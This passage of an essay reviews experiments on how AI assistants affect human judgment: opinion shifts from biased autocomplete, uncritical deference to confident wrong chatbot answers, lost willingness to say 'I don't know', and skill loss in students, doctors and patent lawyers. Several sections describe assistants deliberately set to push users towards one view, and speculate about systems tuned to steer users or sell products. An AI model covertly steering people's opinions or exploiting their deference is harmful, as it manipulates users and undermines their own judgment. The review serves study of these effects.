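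About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the group selected itself. But people who rejected every suggestion were probably less sympathetic to the assistant's view to begin with, which would make a shift harder to detect.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation. They interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session while showing them a replay of it, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often stopped to evaluate a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own point. They then developed the topic it raised, even if they didn't accept its wording. Topics the assistant brought up were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that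 writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could edit anything, although the assistant had influenced which subjects they considered.

In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views again moved towards the assistant's. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. This is discouraging, because a warning label is the cheapest remedy and the one companies would accept most easily. *Emotion Beyond Bias* likewise reports that nudges work about equally well when people know about them.

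Warnings do help in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Perhaps people can discount an argument when they know who is making it, but find it harder to discount a topic that has already come to mind. The warnings also differed, since this one named a political opponent. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

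The autocomplete experiments are limited evidence about ordinary use. The researchers made the assistants one-sided to see how large the effect could be, and a typical email assistant is presumably less biased. They measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may have faded within days, or it may build up in people who write with the same assistant every day. Jakesch, Bhat and Mor Naaman worked on all three studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would be useful.

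### What changes when the arrangement is personal and adaptive

Nobody can present options without arranging them. A menu has to list some dish first, and a country without an opt-out law has an opt-in default. Requiring everyone to choose doesn't fully remove the need for a default. When Virginia required people to decide about organ donation, about 24 per cent of the first million said they were undecided, and the state still had to either treat them as donors or not. So the fact that AI arranges options is not in itself an objection to it. As with television, the fair comparison is with whatever it replaces, and a chatbot's shortlist of hotels may well be better than a search page full of advertisements.

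AI can arrange options differently for each person, which makes a bad arrangement as hard for others to spot as a mistake in a chatbot's answer. Personalisation can also make defaults much better. A single default pension fund has to suit both a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old, while an assistant that knows a person's age can suggest a fund that suits them. The same knowledge would help an assistant find the option that a particular user is least likely to question.

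AI systems can also adjust the arrangement according to how people respond, which makes the small average effect of nudging less reassuring. Suppose effects vary as in Maier and colleagues' model, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An agency that picks one nudge at random should expect almost no effect, but if a system tries ten, measures each accurately and keeps the best, the expected effect is about 0.5. Whether this is good or bad for users depends on whether the system selects for their satisfaction a year later or for insurance sales.

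Finally, millions of people may share the same underlying system, even if each of them sees a personalised version. Röttger and colleagues put the number who draft or refine text with AI in the hundreds of millions. If a thousand newspapers each lean a little in unrelated directions, their effects on public opinion largely cancel out, but a single assistant's lean has nothing to offset it, so a shift too small to matter in one person could decide a close referendum. As *Playing with the dials of belief* points out, people outside the major AI companies know little about how those companies choose their systems' settings, how often they change them, or what the overall effects are.

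## Stopping to think and admitting ignorance

Without an autocomplete tool, a writer who gets stuck has to think of something, look something up or leave the point out. Similarly, people with no answer at hand work on the problem, search for information, or suspend judgment because they do not know enough to answer. Few people would name the lack of an answer as something that helps them judge well, so it is probably a hidden dependency.

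An answer that comes too easily can mislead people even when they thought of it themselves. Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), consists of puzzles that bring a wrong answer to mind. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball.

Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The algebra is easy, and the hard part is suspecting that the first answer needs checking. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* summarises a follow-up by Meyer and Frederick, with 59 studies and over 73,000 participants, in which the wrong answer remained very tempting.

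Frederick contrasts this puzzle with finding the square root of 19,163. No number comes to mind, so people either calculate it (138.43) or realise that they don't know. A chatbot answers even this question instantly, and the person has to decide whether to check the answer.

### Mistaking available knowledge for one's own

People often overestimate what they understand, with or without a computer. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. This overestimate, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking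 pasta. This is probably because people notice at once when they have forgotten a capital city, but can feel that they understand a zipper until they try to explain it.

Knowing that somebody else has the answer may contribute to the illusion. *Too humble for words* cites evidence that people think they can explain a natural phenomenon better if they hear that experts understand it.

In 2015, the psychologists Fisher, Goddu and Keil published nine experiments on how searching the internet affects people's confidence in their own knowledge. Half of the participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works. The others received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help, and the searchers rated themselves higher. Searching raised these ratings even when it turned up nothing useful, so the effect can't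 come only from what people had learned. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the basic result in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, so it is better supported than the colour-naming part of the Google effect.

Experiments by Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher, suggest that the speed of online search is part of what makes people overconfident in their own knowledge. According to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, people who had answered ten questions with Google expected to do better on a later test without it than people who had answered from memory. When Ward delayed the search results by 25 seconds, this extra confidence disappeared. PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that it also fell when people wrote down their own answers before searching. Both changes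 gave people a chance to notice what they didn't know, without making Google less informative.

Inflated confidence is harmful mainly if it leads people to make worse decisions, such as skipping a second medical opinion. Ward thinks it could do this, but these experiments measured what people believed about themselves, not their later decisions.

### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave combined the two lines of research by giving people a chatbot while they solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Their three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants. People could consult the chatbot or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

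The first experiment compared 121 people who had no chatbot with 238 who did. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. People without it got 45.8 per cent of questions right. Access raised that to 71.0 per cent on questions where the chatbot was set to be correct, and lowered it to 31.5 per cent where it was set to be wrong.

People who consulted the chatbot followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people uncritically adopt an AI system's answer in place of their own reasoning. The 80 per cent figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones the puzzles tempt people to give, so some of those who agreed with it would have made the same mistake alone. The 15-point drop is a better measure of the harm because it compares people with and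 without access to the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so their accuracy rose only from 46 to 51 per cent. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question they answered without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Under the deadline, people who used the chatbot at least twice still got 71 per cent right when the chatbot was correct, but only 12 per cent when it was wrong. Because rushed people do worse on their own, they have more to gain from good advice, but they also have less time to catch bad advice.

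In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 per cent. Even with payment and feedback, participants did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The two always came together, so it is unclear which helped more.

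Across the three experiments, wrong answers did less damage to people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short test of reasoning, and more to people who trusted AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly finds that people who enjoyed effortful thinking less were easier to persuade. These are correlations, and people can resist bad advice without reasoning well. In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot once or not at all avoided its mistakes but also missed its good answers, so they were no more accurate than people without access.

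### The break-even point

In the first experiment, people gained 25 points by deferring to the AI when it was right, but deferring hurt them when it was wrong. Whether access helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of the experiment, "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI," describes only the harm.

Suppose it is right on a share *p* of questions. Access then adds 25 points on those questions and subtracts 15 on the rest, so it breaks even when

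25*p* = 15(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 0.375.

If the same gains and losses held at every level of AI accuracy, access would raise people's scores once the AI was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. The unrounded figures give 36 per cent. The same calculation for the third experiment shows how much the answer depends on the person's own performance:

| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Break-even |
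|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who were trying harder did better alone, so they had less to gain from the AI and more to lose. If people had copied every AI answer, the break-even point would have equaled their unaided accuracy. The actual break-even point was lower in all three rows because people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, and perhaps because they asked for help mainly when they were stuck.

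The gains and losses would probably change. People who use an AI system that is nearly always right may stop checking it, and each of its rare mistakes would then do more damage. Still, someone who blindly copied a system that was right 95 per cent of the time would do about twice as well as people working alone did in the first experiment. On short puzzles with definite answers, access to a good current model almost certainly makes people more accurate while they have it, but how well they do after losing it is a separate question.

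The calculation also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a blank, but outside a puzzle test it often is worse. A parent who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine will call a pharmacist, but one who is confident of the wrong dose will give it to the child.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. Its five experiments had 3,132 participants. Each faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Online texts rarely mention such details, and the language model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

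In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask for AI advice declined 3 per cent. In the other four experiments, the rate fell from 17–36 per cent to 1–6 per cent when no money was at stake. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now do with their summaries, and the rate still fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

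Without payment, people answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly when they had no AI and 9.2 per cent when they had it. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

In the series' second experiment to vary the stakes without automatic advice, people without AI got 28 per cent of questions right, said "I don't know" to 32 per cent and got 40 per cent wrong. People with AI got 11 per cent right, said "I don't know" to 2 per cent and got 87 per cent wrong. The AI's answers had replaced correct answers as well as "I don't know" responses, so some people must have given up something they knew or could have worked out.

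Some participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. The payoffs made people a little more careful. Participants with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 2 per cent without the payoffs. They got 16 per cent right instead of 11, and asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still lost an average of about 6 cents per question. Paid participants without AI declined 41 per cent of the questions, got 27 per cent right and lost about half a cent per question.

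Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when they had AI, but payment raised the rate by a few points with or without AI. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgment but not their capacity for it. That seems right, since a small incentive restored some of that willingness. Larger stakes might restore more, but 10 cents is weak evidence about how people behave when their health or savings depend on the answer.

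### When deferring to AI is reasonable

Deferring to a better reasoner is often sensible. Most people take their doctor's word about an X-ray and would make worse decisions if they read it themselves. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone whose chatbot had been right about most things that month had good reason to prefer its answer to leaving the question blank. The experiments show that people defer to the AI when it is unreliable, but they don't show whether people could have known it was unreliable.

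Newer models also make deference more attractive. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so a person using one would frequently have replaced "I don't know" with a correct answer. On mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers can be checked, the best models now outperform nearly everyone who consults them.

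AI models are less dependable on work that calls for interpretation. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm which of their participants' responses counted as declining to answer, but gave up because both models were unreliable at it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging a writer's age from a text. Several treated the style of a passage as evidence of who wrote it, when it showed only how the person had chosen to write. The models that made this mistake most severely reported 73 to 88 per cent confidence. These results show that a model can solve hard problems and still fail at a judgment that looks easy, though two narrow tasks can't show how models perform on open-ended work in general.

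*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) works out what this unevenness means for users. Let *U*(*x*) be the benefit of relying on the AI for a task *x*, compared with doing without it. Someone who relies on it for everything gets the average of *U*(*x*), while someone who knows where it is reliable uses it only when *U*(*x*) is positive and gets the average of max{*U*(*x*), 0}, which is never lower. Suppose the AI improves a person's accuracy by 20 points on half of their tasks and lowers it by 10 on the other half. Relying on it everywhere gains 5 points on average, half of the 10 points gained by relying on it only where it helps.

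### Whether users can tell good advice from bad

People can sometimes recognise bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants rejected 20 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. The difference is small, given that anyone can check the puzzles with simple arithmetic.

Even a small error in judging an AI system's reliability can change how much work people delegate to it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker whose AI system succeeds 65 per cent of the time. A worker who estimates 70 per cent may delegate too much, while one who estimates 60 per cent does more by hand and misses some of the gains.

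Users could learn from experience how reliable a system is if they found out when it was wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that in some everyday uses they do find out, even if the system gives no feedback. A programmer, for instance, sees whether the code runs. But the paper notes that researchers still need to study how people form beliefs about AI when its answers are subjective or impossible to verify.

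Users can most easily catch an AI system's mistakes on checkable problems, but the best systems now make few mistakes there. The systems are less dependable on questions of interpretation, where a user may never get a clear sign that the advice was bad. Years of good answers about spreadsheets could then persuade someone to trust what the same chatbot says about a colleague's motives.

A chatbot's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to its accuracy either. In the study of writers' ages, five of the six models gave confidence ratings that were either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers.

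AI systems could instead decline to advise when they are likely to be wrong. Users would then be left without an answer, which once made them stop and think. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to such a system. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. One version of the system advised on every decision, and another gave no advice on some.

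People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the system's advice when it sometimes withheld advice, apparently because they found it less tiring to deal with. Self-described novices tended to accept less. When the system advised every time, the self-described experts accepted less of its advice as the session went on, although the advice was always sound. People's trust depended on whether they saw themselves as experts and how tired they were of weighing recommendations, neither of which is evidence about the quality of the advice.

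Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random which decisions the system would skip, so that better advice could not explain the results. If a system held back only when it was likely to be wrong, users could also infer from its silence that the question was hard. The experiment did not test whether people would then think longer or ask a different chatbot.

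## Practice and the skills that remain without AI

People get practice from working on a problem without an answer at hand, even if they don't solve it. A junior lawyer who drafts a lease, for example, also learns which clauses landlords and tenants argue about. This training can happen without anyone planning or noticing it, so a law firm that gives its drafting to an AI system may stop training its juniors without deciding to.

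Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that lawyers still become competent through years of effortful practice under supervision. Checking an AI system's drafts is a poor substitute, because the checker needs the judgment that drafting used to teach. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar argument about scientists, clinicians and judges, whose expertise it attributes to "productive struggle". Both arguments are about whole careers, but the experiments so far have lasted from a few minutes to a few months.

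### Three kinds of loss

People who fear that AI will weaken their minds may mean any of three losses. Deskilling means losing a skill one already has. Never-skilling, a term that Riva and colleagues take from a 2026 article on medical education, means failing to acquire a skill during training. The third is a decline in basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which would affect every skill that relies on them. Never-skilling is probably the hardest for people to notice in themselves, because they have no better past performance to compare with.

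*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk to skills as well established in principle. People learn skills through practice and forget them without it, so handing the practice to AI should make skills harder both to learn and to keep.

The evidence for a loss of basic ability is much weaker. Cash and colleagues point out that basic abilities are hard to change. People who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks, but rarely at others. This is only indirect evidence against a loss, since an ability that a few weeks of training can't raise might still decline over decades of disuse. Schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly, and Cash and colleagues leave open whether heavy AI use in early childhood could do the same.

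### When AI does the exercises

The best evidence of never-skilling comes from mathematics classes in Turkish high schools. Riva and colleagues describe the experiment, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 and which involved nearly 1,000 students. Those who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got practice grades 48 per cent higher than students without AI. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17 per cent lower. (A student who would otherwise have scored 60 would have scored about 50.)

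Another group practised with a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. According to Cash and colleagues, these students did no worse in the exam than students who had never had AI. The hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm, though they did not clearly make students better at mathematics.

Riva and colleagues also describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers spent 35 minutes on a task that required an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had used an AI assistant scored about 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, and the others scored about 67 per cent. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4 to 30 points. Developers who had asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to do better on the quiz, but they had chosen to use it that way, so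 their higher scores may have had another cause.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly such an effect can appear, using three experiments of about 15 minutes each with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions, for help with the first 5 to 12 problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

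| Task | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions reduced the group without AI from 163 people to 120 but removed only six people from the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

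Adults don't forget how fractions work in ten minutes, but the people without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they may have been better prepared. Motivation probably mattered too. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may have worn off within the hour.

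In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This fits the Turkish result, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences between them could explain part of the gap. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had access. Both groups had practised without AI, so this difference probably reflects the kind of person who turns down help.

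### Losing a skill one already has

To find evidence of deskilling, researchers need people who were good at something before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Their hospitals introduced an AI system that detects these growths in the video. Riva and colleagues report that, without the system's help, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

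A fall of that size would matter a great deal to patients. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if chance determined which of the later cases had AI, as Cash and colleagues say, other things could have changed between the two periods. The system marked possible growths rather than generating text, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

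People's judgment of the news may be vulnerable too. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real news items from fabricated ones, each a headline with a picture. Participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session they:

1. judged four items alone;
2. discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again;
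3. judged new items alone.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while they were using it. Their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study, almost entirely because they missed more of the fabricated items.

People judged the items behind the 15-point figure just after a long discussion with the chatbot, when they may have been tired or used to having help, so the figure doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. The judgments at the beginning of each session are a better test of what people retained. Accuracy on those fell by 6.8 points, with an uncertainty range from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain. The study had no group without AI, so boredom with the task might have caused the fall. The final analysis included only 67 of the 105 people recruited.

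An earlier experiment by the same group, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), involved 80 people. The chatbot raised their accuracy from about 60 to 90 per cent, but it fell back to 60 when they judged new items without the chatbot. The two experiments are fairly good evidence that persuading people of the right answer doesn't teach them to spot false news, but weak evidence that it makes them worse at spotting it.

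MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detection while performance declined. One participant complained in the first session that the AI cited no sources, but by the last session said it had taught them to cross-reference.

### When people learn more with AI

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Riva and colleagues describe a crossover trial by Kestin and colleagues, in which 194 undergraduates in a physics course each learned one lesson from an AI tutor and another in class. The students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. But the researchers had designed the tutor on the same principles, and they tested students immediately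 after each lesson.

An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI. On a test taken afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed it averaged 63.5 per cent and the others 56.3 per cent. A week later, again without AI, the averages were 53.9 and 50.0 per cent, and the students who had been allowed AI in the first session also wrote better essays.

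Most students who used AI used it to explain things. Students with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing, and a larger share reading and searching, than students who were not allowed it. Only 9 per cent of users mainly had the AI write for them. These users' first essays got higher marks than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of these users, so the result is only suggestive.

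People can also learn from AI at work. The AI assistant for customer-support agents raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15 per cent. Riva and colleagues report that the agents kept part of this gain during outages, when the assistant was unavailable. The company had trained the assistant on text from its best agents, so the others had probably learned good replies by reading its suggestions. While the assistant was working, the least skilled and least experienced agents gained the most, at 30 per cent, whereas the most skilled became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little.

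### Patent lawyers

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) report a rare trial that measured professional judgment over months. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the design in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. The trial enrolled 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, and a random two-thirds of them got an AI drafting assistant. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

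Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that an AI assistant improved lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days. Junior lawyers gained more than senior ones. Everyone then reviewed a patent application without AI, looking for omissions and judging whether its claims fitted the invention. Senior lawyers, who had at least seven years of experience, scored 0.45 standard deviations higher if they had been using the assistant than if they hadn't. Juniors who had used it showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out. Autor describes AI as evening out performance while widening differences in skill.

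The result for juniors is much less certain than this phrase suggests. According to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 juniors did the unaided review, and seven of them had worked without the assistant. Comparing those seven with the other 17 gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the trial detecting it.

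Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Google paid for the study, employed six of its seven authors and is a client of the participating firms. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, combined access to the tool with training in how to use it, so the training may account for some of the seniors' improvement.

Still, the seniors' result, unlike the one from endoscopy, suggests that experienced people don't always lose judgment when they work with AI. A senior lawyer who reads an AI system's draft can compare it with hundreds of earlier drafts and may learn from the differences. A junior has less to compare it with and may just accept it.

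### Why AI helps some people learn and not others

These results seem to depend mainly on whether the AI replaced people's effort or prompted it. Bastani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this, because they decided which students got solutions and which got hints. In most of the other studies, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn anyway.

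A simple calculation shows how one chatbot can have opposite effects. Suppose a student learns the same amount from every exercise. A chatbot's explanations raise that amount by a share *b*, but the student hands over a share *h* of the exercises and learns nothing from them. Compared with working alone, the student learns

(1 − *h*)(1 + *b*)

times as much. If the explanations make each exercise 30 per cent more instructive, a student who hands over a tenth of them learns 17 per cent more than without AI, and one who hands over half learns 35 per cent less. The break-even point is about 23 per cent.

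How much people hand over to AI also depends on their reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would be tested and that their results would affect their pay, while Liu and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain from learning. Contractor and Reyes add that AI removes one reason to learn, because a student can use it to produce a good essay without understanding the topic.

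People may also use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and both spent about the same amount of it learning. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people researched a topic with either Google or an AI system and then wrote advice for a friend from what they had learned. Those who used AI spent less time, learned less and gave less helpful advice. A student who saves an hour with AI may spend it on harder problems or on something else, and short experiments with fixed sessions can't show which.

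Effort is only part of the explanation, though. Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that people who practised writing with AI did better on a writing test a day later, despite putting in less effort. Cash and colleagues think AI's writing can serve as an example to imitate. This may work for skills people can partly learn from good examples, such as writing a clear letter or answering a customer. Solving equations probably requires more practice, because a finished solution doesn't show how someone thought of each step.

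What people would do without AI also matters, as it did with children's television. Without it, the Turkish students would have worked through the exercises themselves, which is good practice. Contractor and Reyes's students would have had to learn an unfamiliar topic from a short introductory text, the library website and ordinary searches, with nobody to explain what they didn't understand.

### Judgment and narrower skills

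Most of the well-controlled experiments tested skills or knowledge narrower than judgment. School mathematics and programming quizzes have definite answers, and a person who gets worse at fractions doesn't necessarily get worse at weighing incomplete evidence. Liu and colleagues reply that fractions are a foundation for algebra and more complex reasoning. That is a good reason to worry about children, but they tested people from an online research platform, not children learning fractions for the first time.

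The studies of endoscopists, news readers and patent lawyers come closer to measuring judgment. Only the trial with patent lawyers had a randomly assigned group without AI. Seniors improved in that trial, but the results for juniors were inconclusive. Customer-support agents also use some judgment to work out what a customer's problem is, but the main measure was how many issues they resolved. There is therefore good evidence that people learn less when AI does their exercises, but only weak evidence that experienced people's judgment declines.

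For judgment, never acquiring a skill (never-skilling) is probably a greater danger than losing one (deskilling). The senior patent lawyers had practised for at least seven years, most of that time without AI good enough to draft a patent. Their improvement doesn't show that someone who starts with AI will reach the same level. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI is taking over the routine work that used to train future experts. Tests of senior lawyers wouldn't show the effect of losing that training, because those lawyers have already had it.

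## People who disagree

When a supervisor sends back a junior lawyer's draft lease with objections, the lawyer gets some practice and the lease improves. People correct each other like this all the time, often unasked, but few would list an argumentative colleague among the things that help them think. If they take their plans and quarrels to an AI assistant first, they may hear fewer objections than before, or more, depending on how the assistant responds.

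### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. Listeners would be easy to cheat if they believed everything, but they would miss a lot of useful information if they believed only trusted friends. Arguments help because listeners can check a speaker's reasons without having to trust the speaker.

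If this is right, people should judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own. Someone making a case should look for reasons in its favour and needn't look very hard, because the other person will point out any weakness. The listener should be stricter, because accepting a bad argument can do them harm. When two people disagree, each therefore tests the other's reasons properly, whereas someone thinking alone produces reasons for one side and nobody tests them.

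Earlier studies found that people who defended an opinion to an experimenter gave shallow arguments and rarely anticipated objections. Mercier and Sperber point out that the experimenter never challenged them. When researchers asked mock jurors to reach a verdict and then presented a different one, nearly all of them could find arguments against the different verdict.

In 2015 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested the double standard directly. People solved reasoning problems, wrote down their arguments, and then judged arguments that others had supposedly given for the same problems. One was really their own. Among participants who didn't notice, 56 per cent rejected it in one experiment and 58 per cent in another, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. But Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that about half the participants did notice,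 and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those participants tended to do well on the problems, so the result may mostly describe people who weren't paying much attention.

### The Wason selection task

The standard demonstration uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to work out which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

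- **A** needs turning, because an odd number on the back would break the rule.
- **K** doesn't, because the rule makes no claim about consonants.
- **4** doesn't either. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and a consonant wouldn't break it.
- **7** needs turning, because a vowel on the back would break the rule.

Many people choose A and 4, the cards that the rule mentions. Only about one in ten gets the right answer alone. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone chose A and 7, but 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. (Mercier and Sperber give the group figure as 80 per cent.)

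The groups' success can't be explained entirely by a clever member telling the others the answer. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of six includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43 per cent. Many of the successful groups must have worked it out together. For example, one member might see that the 4 can't break the rule, and another that the 7 can. Transcripts of such discussions also show that most people gave up their first answer only after someone had convinced them it was wrong.

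Moshman and Geil had only 20 groups. In *DeliData* (2021), Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos recorded 500 groups discussing the puzzle in an online chat and found a much smaller improvement, from 11 per cent correct answers before the discussion to 33 per cent after it. In 44 per cent of the groups that ended up with the right answer, no member had started with it. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) likewise concludes from these data that discussion did more than spread the best member's answer.

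Most participants were online workers earning a couple of dollars, and about a fifth never posted a message. This may explain why these groups did worse than the students in 1998. In 18 pilot groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, correct answers rose from 19 to 57 per cent. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without talking, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

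### Objections to the theory
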